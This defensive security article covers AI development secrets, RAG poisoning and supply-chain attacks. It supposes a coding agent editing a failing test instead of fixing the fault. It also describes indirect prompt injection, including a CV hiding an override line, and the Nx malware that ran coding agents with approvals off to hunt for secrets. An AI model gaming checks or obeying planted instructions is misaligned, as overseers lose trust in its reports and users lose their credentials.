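# Securing AI development environments, configuration and RAG knowledge bases against leaks and tampering

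## What has to be protected, and from whom

Securing AI development means protecting the program code, passwords, keys, settings and documents used to build AI systems, and the machines that hold them, from anyone who might read or change them without permission. Any software company faces most of these dangers. Others arise because a language model's behaviour depends on ordinary text as well as on code.

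The example here is an invented company that sells coffee machines online. Six of its staff are building an assistant to answer customers' questions about orders, repairs and refunds. The core of the assistant is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). The company rents the model from a supplier and builds the rest itself.

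### What the team holds

The team's development environment consists of the machines, accounts, repositories and automated build servers it uses to write, test and release the assistant. On GitHub, a service that hosts code, a repository is like a project folder that also keeps the revision history of every file. A commit is a saved change to that folder, with a unique identifier and a record of what changed, who changed it and when. Anyone can read a public repository, but only the owner and people the owner has chosen can see a private one.

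Much of the code comes from strangers, who publish it for others to use in units called packages. A package that the team's program needs is called a dependency. Developers fetch packages by name from a registry, an online catalogue. SLSA, a framework for securing the way software is made, explains in *Build* that the registry ties each name to a file, and that the maker can later tie the same name to a new file. Unless the team asks for an exact version, the same request may bring in different code next week.

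Each time a developer commits a change, a build server collects the code and its packages, assembles them into a program and runs tests. It starts from a clean environment and uses only committed code, as TechTarget's *build server* entry explains, so unfinished work on a developer's laptop stays out of the release. But a harmful commit will also enter the release unless a test or a colleague catches it.

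Developers and build servers both need credentials, also called secrets, which are passwords, keys or tokens that give whoever holds them access to a system. This team has one each for the model supplier, the repository and the payment service, and two for its document store, one read-only and one that allows changes.

Configuration also needs protection. It consists of the settings that the team keeps apart from the main program code, such as which version of the model to use or the largest refund the assistant may offer. One of these settings, the system prompt, is written in plain English and contains standing instructions that a developer gives the model ahead of the customer's message. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives an example line that tells the model to act as a helpful, concise financial assistant. The coffee company's prompt describes a polite support assistant that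 must never promise more than €200. Anyone who edits that prompt changes what the assistant does without changing any code.

Two of the developers also use a coding agent, an AI system that reads files, runs commands and edits code for them. The agent takes guidance from an instruction file, a text file in the project such as AGENTS.md. It connects to outside tools and data through helper programs called servers, which use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

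The last things to protect are the documents, such as repair manuals, refund policies, staff memos and meeting minutes. The team copies many of them into a knowledge base, the collection of texts that the assistant searches before it answers.

### How the assistant finds its answers

The rented model has no information about the company's refund policy. The team could train it further on company documents, but would have to train it again whenever a policy changed. Instead, the team uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds texts relevant to each question and gives them to the model along with the question. IBM's *What are RAG vector databases?* points out that an organisation need only update the data to change the answers. This also makes the knowledge base worth attacking, because an attacker who alters the data can change the answers too.

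Before any customer writes in, a program splits each document into chunks, the pieces that the system will store and retrieve, often about a paragraph long. Large chunks make the search imprecise, and small ones lose the context needed to understand them. An embedding model, separate from the one that writes the answers, then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to those of passages with similar meanings. IBM compares embeddings to map coordinates, which are the same for "New York City" and "NYC" even though the names differ. The program saves the embeddings in a vector database, which can find those nearest to any given one.

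Now a customer asks, "How long do I have to return my machine?" The same embedding model converts the question into numbers, and the database compares them with the numbers for each chunk. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers when one treats them as arrows from a common origin:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the question's embedding and $d$ is a chunk's. The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom line, which is the product of the arrows' lengths, leaves a result that depends only on their directions. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

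Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the question be (3, 4) and a chunk (4, 3). The products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, each arrow has length 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Suppose the knowledge base holds three chunks about returns:

| Chunk | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's policy: returns within 60 days | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
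| Memo for managers: allow 90 days if a customer threatens to leave | (7, 24) | 0.94 |
| Current policy: returns within 30 days | (0, 5) | 0.80 |

In top-k retrieval, the database returns the k highest-scoring chunks. With k set to 2, it returns last year's policy and the managers' memo, and leaves out the only chunk that is both correct and meant for customers. The program places the two returned chunks alongside the system prompt and the question in the model's context, which is all the text the model receives for this answer. The model then writes a reply that quite possibly promises 60 days and perhaps mentions the trick for getting 90.

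A RAG system can return false or restricted text without any attack, because its search ranks text by relevance. A similarity score doesn't measure whether a chunk is true or whether the person asking is allowed to see it. Some systems add keyword search or a second round of ranking, which may reorder the results, but they still sort by relevance.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides this path into six stages: the outside sources, their conversion into chunks and embeddings, retrieval, the assembly of the context, generation, and delivery of the response. Its central observation is that an attacker can work through the external texts or the retrieval step without changing the model or the customer's visible question. In 42 of the 64 attack studies it collected, the attacker starts by planting harmful material before retrieval begins,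 as PoisonedRAG does with false documents in a knowledge base.

### Leaks, tampering and the permissions that stand in their way

A leak discloses information to someone who is not authorised to read it. Tampering is an unauthorised change to code, settings or data, made by a person or a program. *FIPS 199*, a US federal standard, calls these a loss of confidentiality and a loss of integrity, and adds a third category, loss of availability, in which people can no longer get at information or use the system. If a stranger reads the managers' memo, that is a leak. If the stranger changes 30 days to 300, that is tampering. If a flood of requests knocks the assistant offline for an afternoon, the company has lost availability, though its documents are still secret and correct. One act can fall into two categories. Wiping the knowledge base is tampering, since the standard puts destruction under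 integrity, but it is also a loss of availability because customers can no longer get answers.

Two checks normally control access to the data. IEEE's *Authentication* page distinguishes authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, from authorisation, which determines what that person or program may do once the system has verified its identity. The permissions that matter most here are read permission, which lets its holder see or copy a file, and write permission, which lets its holder change one. The assistant needs to read the knowledge base but has no reason to write to it, whereas the program that loads new manuals has to write. Giving each person or program only the access its task needs is called the principle of least privilege. Many companies grant permissions to roles, such as "finance staff", and then assign people or programs to those roles. This is called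 role-based access control. If the coffee company one day sells its assistant to other shops, each shop becomes a tenant, a customer whose data must be kept separate from that of other customers on the same system.

A single mistake can lead to both leaks and tampering. Suppose a developer in a hurry puts the write key for the knowledge base in a script and commits the script to a public repository. The key has leaked, but the documents are still intact. A stranger then copies the key and connects. Authentication succeeds because the database checks only the key, not who is using it, and authorisation succeeds because the key grants permission to write. The stranger replaces the refund policy with a paragraph asking customers to confirm their card numbers at a web address the stranger controls, and the assistant passes the request on. The tampering causes another leak when the first customer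 enters a card number. If the developer had exposed the read key instead, the stranger could have copied every document in the store but altered none of them.

In a RAG system, a retrieval program reads the knowledge base on the customer's behalf, and that program may have permission to read everything. A designer therefore has to decide whose permissions retrieval uses, as Microsoft's designers did for the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Keeping a confidential chunk in the context and relying on the model not to reveal it is risky. NIST notes that a user can sometimes obtain text that was meant only to be summarised, such as database rows or passages from a PDF, just by asking for it.

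### Who might do the damage

An outsider starts with no authorised access and has to find some, such as a leaked key, a weak password or a folder that somebody left open. With a knowledge base there may be an easier way. If the coffee company loads customer reviews into its knowledge base so that the assistant can discuss common faults, anyone who posts a review can add text to it without a credential.

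An attack can come through a supplier that is itself a victim. CISA (2021), the US cybersecurity agency, describes a software supply chain attack as one in which an intruder gets into a vendor's network and plants malicious code in the software before the vendor sends it to customers. This route attracts attackers because customers install the code themselves and run it with their own permissions. NIST observes that AI projects have more such suppliers than most projects, since they depend on third-party data, models and plug-ins as well as packages.

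Insiders already have access. The *insider* entry in NIST's online glossary covers any "entity" inside the security perimeter that is authorised to use a system and uses it in a way that those who granted the authorisation did not approve. A support clerk who rewrites the refund policy to suit a friend fits that definition. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* also includes careless and unintentional acts, so the hurried developer with the write key is an insider threat too.

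The word "entity" can also include an AI agent, which is a language model that a program has connected to tools. The program carries out the action specified in the model's output, adds the result to the context, and runs the model again for the next step. Suppose the team asks its coding agent to make a failing test pass and gives it write permission for the whole repository. The agent could correct the fault, or it could edit the test or a setting that the test depends on. It might do the latter because someone had planted text that steered it, or because the edit was an easy way to reach the goal and nobody had thought to forbid it. In the second case, "attacker" is a loose word for the agent, since there may be no hostile person involved. The change is still unauthorised, and authentication doesn't prevent it because the agent has genuine credentials supplied by its owners.

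### When a document works as an instruction

Conventional software mostly treats text as data. If a customer review contains the words "refund every order", the shop's program stores and displays them without issuing any refunds. The best-known exception is SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of database language into a web form and a poorly written program passes it to the database as part of a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this because a database handles commands and values differently, and a properly written query keeps the two separate whatever the visitor types.

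Language models offer no such separation. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token from all the text so far. The system prompt, the customer's question and the retrieved chunks arrive as one sequence. A developer can label the parts, but the labels are also text in that sequence, and how reliably the model follows them depends on its training.

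Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. The user may type it, or a third party may leave it in a document or web page that a model later processes, which is called indirect prompt injection. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where one applicant has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The applicant can do this without an account on the system. Indirect injection often harms the model's own user, who asked an innocent question and cannot see what the system retrieved to answer it.

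A false document differs from an injected instruction, even though both can arrive through the knowledge base and NIST classifies knowledge-base poisoning under indirect prompt injection. The chunk with the 300-day figure contains a false statement but no instructions, and a model that repeats it is answering from the documents, as its developers intended. A search for suspicious commands would find nothing in it.

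How much an injected instruction can do depends on which tools the model can use. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when an attacker with fewer privileges gets it to act on their behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because he thinks no fix will remove the weakness entirely. If the coffee company's assistant can only write replies, the worst it can do is write a bad one or reveal something in its context. Once the team connects it to the payment service, a sentence in a customer's review may be enough to make it send a refund.

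## Credentials, code and documents published by mistake

The developer in the earlier example leaked the write key by typing it into a script. A developer who uses a coding agent can also leak a key without typing it, because the agent's program may save it in a file that nobody thinks to open. In November 2026 Apiiro, a company that sells application security software, published a count of how often this had happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

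### A permission that contains a password

Claude Code prompts the user for approval before running most shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. The prompts are frequent, and one possible reply is "Yes, and don't ask again". If the user chooses it, the program saves an "allow" rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a settings file inside the project folder, so that it can recognise the command next time. As iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* explains, some rules record a pattern, while others record the exact command, including any secret typed into it.

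Suppose someone at the coffee company asks the agent to look up an order in the test database. The agent finds the password in the project's configuration and proposes this:

`PGPASSWORD=barista1 psql -h db.example.com`

The developer reads only as far as "psql", the name of a common database program, and permanently approves the command. This saves the password in plain text in the settings file. In a February 2026 account on the security blog ironPeak, a developer describes doing the same thing. They had been approving commands after looking at them for half a second, and later found the settings file, including its secrets, in a repository.

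The secrets accumulate with use. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Apiiro found a real secret in one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes, but in fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, so the cause is the program around the model. Of the 16 coding agents it examined, only Claude Code wrote the complete command to a project file by default.

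This would matter little if the settings file stayed on the developer's machine, as Anthropic intended. Git, which keeps a repository's revision history, skips any file that matches an ignore rule. When Claude Code creates the settings file, it adds such a rule to the developer's global list, which covers every project on that computer. It doesn't add one to `.gitignore`, the list that is part of the project itself, so a colleague who copies the project to another laptop doesn't get the rule. The protection also fails if the folder becomes a repository only after the file is created, or if somebody has already committed the file. Git applies ignore rules only to files it isn't yet tracking, so once the file is committed, each new approval is saved in a file that Git treats as part of the project, and Claude Code gives no warning.

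### What Apiiro counted

Apiiro searched public GitHub from 1 to 3 November 2026 and found 104,185 copies of the file in 103,617 repositories. It judged that 1,122 of the copies, about one in 93, contained real secrets, 1,379 distinct ones in total. More than a third of these secrets gave direct access to a database. Adding older versions of the file, a settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved transcripts of agents' sessions brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Most belonged to individuals, but 63 organisations were also affected. One secret was the owner's password for a medical-records app's database.

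It is less clear how many of these secrets would have let a stranger in, because Apiiro didn't try any of them, though one organisation it warned confirmed that its key was live. Apiiro counted something as a "real secret" if it was a key in a known provider's format, or a password next to a publicly reachable address, and an AI reviewer had also accepted it (Reed, 2026, *SecBlog Weekly 011*). Some of the 2,539 may be expired or dummy values, and the count excludes passwords without an address beside them. Apiiro also has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. The mechanism is better supported than the total, since others had reported it before Apiiro did, and Anthropic doesn't dispute it.

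A second count suggests how many of the leaked credentials might work. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, examined everything developers uploaded to GitHub between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including material that was no longer visible. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian found 31,088 distinct credentials from these settings files, of which 5,343, or 17%, worked when detected. The number that worked is probably higher, because many kinds of password can't be tested automatically. Monthly leaks peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and had fallen to 959 by October. GitGuardian said it did not know what had changed and that the question was one for Anthropic.

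Anthropic issued no formal statement, according to Xataka's *Pulsar "Sí, y no vuelvas a preguntar" en Claude Code parecía inofensivo*, but Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News on 7 November. "Historically Claude Code has not done secret scrubbing," he wrote. He said the team was looking at ways to prevent the leaks and would try a basic secret scanner and a change to auto mode, which spares developers from maintaining lists of permitted commands. He recommended auto mode in the meantime, but agreed when a reader pointed out that the same exposure could happen there.

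Cherny also argued that people must have created and committed the exposed copies by hand, because Claude Code excludes the file from Git when creating it. GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret inside a rule in the exact form that the permission prompt writes, which is good evidence that Claude Code wrote the rules. It is weaker evidence of who first committed the files, since a person could have committed a harmless copy to which Claude Code later added secrets. Apiiro traced 1,105 repositories with a real secret, and in 539 of them a commit that listed Claude as co-author had changed the file, even though Claude Code's maker says nobody should commit it. Cornelißen notes that Claude Code's instructions for making commits include a warning about two other files well known for holding secrets, but not about this one.

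### Do coding agents make people leak more?

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 3.2% of the public commits in 2025 that named Claude Code as co-author leaked a secret, against 1.5% of all public commits. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, turns this comparison into a causal claim that the tools "doubled the rate" of leaks.

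The figures don't establish that, because nobody assigned developers at random to work with or without Claude Code. Those who chose it may, for example, have been newer to programming than the rest, or more often starting projects that connect to many outside services, each with its own key. GitGuardian also recognises an assisted commit by a line in its description, so it counts a commit without that line as ordinary, however much of it an AI system wrote.

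Size matters too. From April 2025 the average Claude Code commit had about twice as many lines as the average human one. If every line were equally risky, a commit of double length would escape only when both halves did, and its chance of leaking something would be

$$1-(1-0.015)^2\approx 0.030$$

or 3.0%, which is nearly the whole gap. This is only a rough calculation, as leaks don't fall evenly across lines. And it doesn't clear the tool, because the agent may be the reason the commits were so long. But it does mean that the agent need not have been any more careless per line than a person.

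GitGuardian reports that the rate of secrets in Claude Code commits peaked at 31 per 1,000 commits in August 2025 and was down to 13 per 1,000 in December, roughly the human rate. The year's 3.2% is 32 per 1,000, which is higher than the peak month, so the annual and monthly figures must have been counted differently. Commit lengths had also evened out by the end of the year, and GitGuardian notes that the drop in the rate coincided with the release of a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in late September. Either change could explain the improvement, or the people using the tool could have changed as it grew from 22 commits in January to 2.16 million in December.

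A fairer test would compare the same developers' work with and without the agent, on similar projects and in commits of similar length. No such test is necessary for the settings file, because the file itself shows how the approval prompt led to the stored password.

### Other files that collect credentials

An MCP server usually needs a key for the outside service it connects to, and many developers put the key straight into the server's configuration file. GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, worked. It partly blames official setup guides, some of which show a key in the command that starts the server, or a database address that includes the username and password. Better instructions would help here, because developers store these secrets on purpose when they follow the guides. The Claude Code rules are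 a by-product that the developer never asked for, so fixing that leak requires changing the program.

A configuration file can leak even if it is never uploaded to GitHub. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that other users of a shared machine may be able to read a key stored in plain text, and that backup software may copy it to cloud storage. Malicious programs also search developers' machines for such files, as in the Nx attack. An MCP configuration file can itself start a program, which is the danger in TrustFall.

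Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro also found credentials in chat transcripts, in the memory files agents use to carry information from one session to the next, and in handover and deployment notes. These are harder to police than a settings file because they have no fixed name and read like ordinary prose. Apiiro advises treating all of an agent's folders like `.env`, the file where developers usually keep secrets and which most know not to publish.

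Published packages can also leak credentials. Lakera's *your ai coding assistant just shipped your api keys* describes a scan of about 46,500 new or updated packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry. Of these, 428 included the Claude Code settings file, and 33 of those files held credentials. That is one in 13, a much higher rate than Apiiro's one in 93, but the two companies used different definitions. The credentials Lakera found included email and password pairs for test accounts, according to IT Brief UK.

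### Why scanners miss ordinary passwords

Apiiro ran two widely used scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, over its 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 (50%) and TruffleHog flagged 643 (57%). Both missed 215, so only 300 files set off both tools, and a team running the pair would have caught 907, or 81%. The two evidently detect different things, so adding a second free scanner is an inexpensive way to catch more.

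Scanners mainly use two clues. The first is a known format. GitLab, a code-hosting service that competes with GitHub, starts its personal access tokens with `glpat-`, and a scanner that finds those characters followed by a string of the right length can be fairly sure of what it has found. The other clue is randomness, which many scanners measure with Shannon entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

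Here $p_i$ is the share of the string made up of character $i$. The result, in bits per character, is 0 for a string that repeats one character and rises as the characters become more varied.

The password `barista1` has eight characters. The letter "a" appears twice, so its share is 2/8, and each of the other six characters has a share of 1/8:

$$H=\tfrac{2}{8}\log_2 4+6\times\tfrac{1}{8}\log_2 8=0.5+2.25=2.75$$

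In a made-up random token of 16 different characters, each character has a share of 1/16, so the entropy is $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits per character.

| String | Makeup | Entropy (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|
| `barista1` | 8 characters, one used twice | 2.75 |
| `keyboard` | 8 characters, all different | 3.00 |
| `q7Zr2KxP9mTb4WvL` | 16 characters, all different | 4.00 |

A scanner that flags everything above 3.5 will catch the token but miss the password. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 would catch the password, but also "keyboard" and many other harmless words in any program. An eight-character password can't score above 3 however random it is, because the formula measures only the variety of characters within the string, not how hard it is to guess.

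A scanner can detect passwords better by checking the text around them. Whatever follows `PGPASSWORD=` is probably a password, even if it is a dictionary word. But each program accepts passwords in its own way, so someone has to write a rule for each, and these rules also match dummy passwords in manuals and examples. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) quotes a Lakera researcher on the same difficulty with credentials inside approved command strings in a tool's local settings, where established scanners were not designed to look.

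Some teams reduce false alarms by having the scanner test each key with the service that issued it. QDash's *Credential Scanning*, the documentation of a software project, describes using two scanners. Gitleaks checks changes on the developer's machine before they enter the Git history, and TruffleHog later searches the history on the build server and reports only secrets it has verified. The verified list is short and trustworthy, but it omits any secret the scanner cannot test, such as a database password, which has no public issuer. GitGuardian, which sells a rival method of ranking leaked secrets, says that 46% of those it rates as critical cannot be verified this way.

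### Why deleting the file is not enough

A developer who notices the password will probably delete the file and commit the deletion, but the earlier commit still contains the file, and anyone with access to the repository can open it. Apiiro found 734 further secrets, in 509 repositories, that remained only in the commit history.

An owner can rewrite a repository's Git history, but only in their own copy. The old history remains in clones on other people's computers and in forks, which are separate copies of the repository under other accounts. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* describes a study of 50 AI companies in which the security company Wiz found, in a deleted fork, a token that gave access to about a thousand private models. Docker images, which are ready-to-run bundles of software, also multiply copies of a secret. GitGuardian found one Cloudflare token in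 559 versions of a single image.

The owner therefore has to make the secret useless by revoking it, so that the system that issued it no longer accepts it. Rotating a credential means replacing it with a new one and then revoking the old one. Cornelißen and Apiiro both advise rotating the credential before cleaning up the repository, because the old one still works until it is revoked.

Many owners never replace a leaked key. GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. The share was 77% among those from 2025, so it seems that owners who don't replace a key within the first year mostly never do. Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, found that 81% of the keys it had reported to their owners still worked six months later. According to Techzine's *Docker Hub contains treasure trove of 10,000+ images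 with exposed secrets*, a study of Docker images by the security company Flare found that about a quarter of developers removed the exposed secret within a day or two, but three quarters failed to replace the underlying key.

Leaked keys stay active partly because of negligence and partly because revoking them can break working systems. A team may have copied the same key into the build server, several repositories and a customer's system without keeping a list, and revoking it will break any program they forgot to update. In a planned rotation, the team can issue a second key, move each program over, and revoke the first when nothing uses it any more. A public leak leaves no time for that, so the company has to either revoke the key immediately and accept an outage or leave it open to misuse while the team looks for every copy.

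Truffle Security's new revocation programme means that owners no longer make some of these decisions. According to Reed, it either revokes a key through the issuer's own system or passes the verified key to the issuer, which has 14 days to revoke it. Sixteen issuers have joined, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The programme can't help with `barista1`, because only the company can change the password of its own database.

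### Keeping credentials out in the first place

The easiest protection is a line in each project's `.gitignore` naming the settings file. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* recommends adding a push rule, which makes the server reject any upload that adds a file of that name. The rule works however a developer's laptop is set up, but it checks only newly added files. It lets through changes to a copy that Git already tracks, so a team has to remove existing copies first. A rule set for a whole group of projects also applies only to projects created afterwards. GitLab also sells push protection, which scans the contents of each upload, whatever the file name. That includes the agent's memory files, but like other scanners it can miss a password made of ordinary words.

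Developers can also keep the secret out of the command by using a variable such as `$DB_URL`. The computer fills in the database address and password when the command runs, and the saved rule contains only the variable's name. Apiiro also recommends approving patterns such as `Bash(npm run:*)`, which permits any script listed in the project, so that no literal command gets saved. However, an agent that can edit the list of scripts can then add a new command and run it without further approval.

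The value of `$DB_URL` can come from a secret manager, a protected store from which programs fetch credentials when they need them. It can record who fetched what, and it lets the team change a password in one place instead of a dozen. It doesn't stop a program from printing a password it has fetched, and if an agent prints one, the password will remain in the session transcript. The program must also prove to the secret manager that it is entitled to the password. If it does this with another stored password, that password needs protecting too.

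Workload identity deals with this last difficulty by removing the need for a stored password. A workload is a running program, such as one job on a build server. GitGuardian recommends SPIFFE, a standard under which each workload receives verifiable proof of its identity. At the coffee company, the build server might start the job that loads new manuals into the knowledge base. The platform running the server would give the job a signed statement of which project and task it belongs to, and the job would present that statement to an access service. The service would check the signature, look up what the task may do, and issue a credential that lasts 15 minutes and only allows writing to the knowledge base.

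If that credential ends up in a log or a settings file, it will have expired long before anyone carries out a survey like Apiiro's. A thief who is already watching could still use it within the 15 minutes, so the narrow permission matters as much as the short life. An intruder who controls the job itself can request a new credential each time. Reed suggests replacing keys that must last longer every 60 to 90 days, though he says this figure is his own and not a published standard.

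### Leaks that nobody can revoke

A company can change a leaked password, but it has no similar remedy once people have read a leaked document. Anthropic had two leaks of this second kind within a week in March 2026.

On 26 March, Fortune magazine reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files connected with Anthropic's blog were publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a then-unreleased model. The files were in a content management system, the software staff use to write and store web pages. The system made uploaded files public by default. Anthropic attributed the exposure to human error in configuring the system and closed off access after Fortune contacted the company.

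Five days later, a new release of Claude Code on npm included a source map, a file that links the compressed code customers receive to the original source so that programmers can trace faults. Anyone could use it to recover roughly half a million lines of Claude Code's source. Anthropic told reporters that human error in packaging had caused the leak, that nobody had broken in, and that the release had exposed no customer data or credentials. It withdrew the package, but people had already copied the code to GitHub. As the copyright owner, Anthropic could ask for those copies to be removed, but it could not disable the leaked code the way it could revoke a leaked key.

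Leaks like these need to be caught before publication. For packages, it helps to list the files that may be included. An npm project can do this in its `files` setting, which excludes everything else with few exceptions. Projects more commonly list the files to exclude, but that misses any file nobody anticipated, such as `.claude/settings.local.json` before 2025. Permitting a whole folder is still risky, because a build tool may write a source map into it. As a stricter check, the build server can compare each file in the finished package with an approved list and stop the release if any file is new. This will sometimes stop a release over a harmless file, which a person will then have to spend a minute approving.

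For documents, the equivalent is a store that is private by default. Uploading a file makes it visible only to staff, and publishing it is a separate step that requires its own permission. People will still forget settings, but the mistake then leaves a picture missing from a web page, which somebody soon notices, instead of putting a draft on the internet as it would with a public default.

Agents need the same default wherever they put their files. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that agents had posted internal images, including billing records, from more than 300 organisations. A scanner that searches text for keys would find nothing in a picture of an invoice, and the customer's name on it can't be replaced the way a leaked key can.

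## The Nx attack: a malicious package searches developers' machines

Unlike most of the leaks described so far, the Nx leak was deliberate. In August 2025, attackers put a malicious program inside Nx, a free tool that works out which parts of a large JavaScript project need rebuilding and testing after a change. Developers were installing Nx about six million times a week. The program took secrets from developers' machines and published them through the developers' own GitHub accounts.

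### How the attackers got into Nx

Publishing a new version of an npm package requires the maintainers' credentials. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's report, explains how the attackers obtained them. Anyone can propose a change to a public repository by opening a pull request, and an automated job on Nx's build server checked that each request's title was in the right format. The job inserted the title into a shell command without making it safe first, the same kind of mistake that allows SQL injection. The attackers put commands in a title, and the server ran them.

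The job also had more access than it needed. In February 2023 GitHub made read-only access the default for such jobs in new repositories, but Nx's repository was older, so its jobs could still write. The attackers used this access to start Nx's publishing process with their own script in place of the real one. The process held the npm token, and the script sent it to them.

On 26 August they used the token to publish malicious versions of Nx and several related packages, which stayed on npm for four hours.

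### What the package did

An npm package can include a script that runs automatically after installation, normally to finish setting the package up. In the malicious versions of Nx, this script searched the developer's machine. According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the Nx team found that Nx Console, its extension for the code editor VS Code, had installed malicious versions for some developers who had not typed an install command.

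The script first collected GitHub and npm tokens, along with environment variables, which are values the operating system passes to programs and often include keys. It then checked for three command-line coding agents (Claude Code, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q). If it found one, it started the agent with approval prompts switched off and asked it in ordinary English to list files that might be valuable. Finally, it used GitHub's command-line program, which the developer had already logged into, to create a public repository in the developer's account and upload everything there.

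GitGuardian (2025) found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories, and about half of the secrets still worked when it checked. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* estimates that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed, and others may have run the script without it uploading anything.

GitHub soon removed the repositories, but Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day later. On 28 August the attackers began using the tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 such repositories, containing 82,901 secrets, while Wiz counted just over 6,700. Very few owners had replaced their tokens before GitHub revoked the leaked ones in bulk, and by the evening of 30 August only about 5% still worked.

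### Why the attackers needed no flaw in the agents

StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for build servers, called this the first known case of malware using developers' own AI tools. The attackers didn't have to break into those tools, because any program a user starts normally gets the same access as the user's account. The installation script and the agent could therefore read whatever the developer could.

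The script started the agent through its normal command line, so the agent received the malicious prompt as a trusted instruction, just as it would have received the developer's own. This was therefore not indirect prompt injection, and a defence that separates trusted instructions from untrusted documents would not have helped. The option that switches off approvals is also an official feature, meant for unattended work.

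The agent gave the attackers no extra access, but it could judge which files were likely to hold secrets. An ordinary script looks for file names its author chose in advance, whereas an agent may recognise that `notes-old.txt` probably contains passwords. Wiz adds that using an agent may also help malware avoid detection, but gives it more ways to fail.

The AI agents' searches often failed. GitGuardian found that the agents had written the requested list on only 95 of 366 machines (26%), and suggested that many had refused. Wiz found that Claude refused almost a quarter of the time, and that refusals became more common when the attackers reworded the prompt to describe the search as authorised security testing. Other attempts failed because the agent had no credit left or wasn't set up properly, or because Claude Code required a person to confirm that approvals should be off. Gemini's default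 restriction to the project folder stopped almost a quarter of its attempts. Many searches that did run covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

In Wiz's sample, the agents' searches led to the upload of more than 20,000 files, but these contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets. The script's ordinary code, which collected tokens from known places, did most of the harm. These results are for the agents of August 2025. A more capable agent would probably search better, but it might also refuse more often.

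### Three attacks in 2026

In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a Python package that gives programs a single way to call hundreds of language models. LiteLLM's build server used a security scanner called Trivy, which attackers had already compromised, and the same server held the credentials for publishing to PyPI, the main Python registry. *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026), posted to a security mailing list the same day, linked the attack to Trivy. LiteLLM's team said only that it believed the compromise had started with Trivy, in a statement reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*.

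NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* records that the malicious packages were uploaded at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and that PyPI quarantined them at 13:38. The code stole secrets and was built to survive a restart. It was discovered because of a bug. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) explains that an MCP plug-in in Cursor, an AI code editor, had fetched LiteLLM as an indirect dependency, and the malware then started copies of itself until the machine ran out of memory. Callum McMahon, who reported the malware to PyPI, used Claude to confirm it. Willison (2026), in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*, quotes Claude's finding from a fresh download in an isolated container.

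Nx had a second incident in May. Hsu traces it to TanStack, another set of JavaScript packages, in the team's report, *Postmortem*. On 11 May attackers published 84 malicious versions of TanStack packages, and an Nx contributor installed one of them 77 minutes later while working on an outside project. Within 74 seconds the malware was using the contributor's GitHub token. A week later the attackers released a malicious version of Nx Console under the contributor's name. A maintainer who wasn't expecting a release spotted it from the email that Microsoft's extension marketplace sends after every upload. The marketplaces recorded a total of 69 installs and downloads, but Nx's own data showed about 6,000 activations, and the team had not reconciled the figures when it published the report.

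The third attack began when Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, exposed a key Cursor had given it for a shared data store. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that the key was read-only, but the store held transcripts of coding-agent sessions, a few of which contained credentials. The attacker used those to enter Cursor's internal tools, found more credentials there, and used one of them to put tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace.

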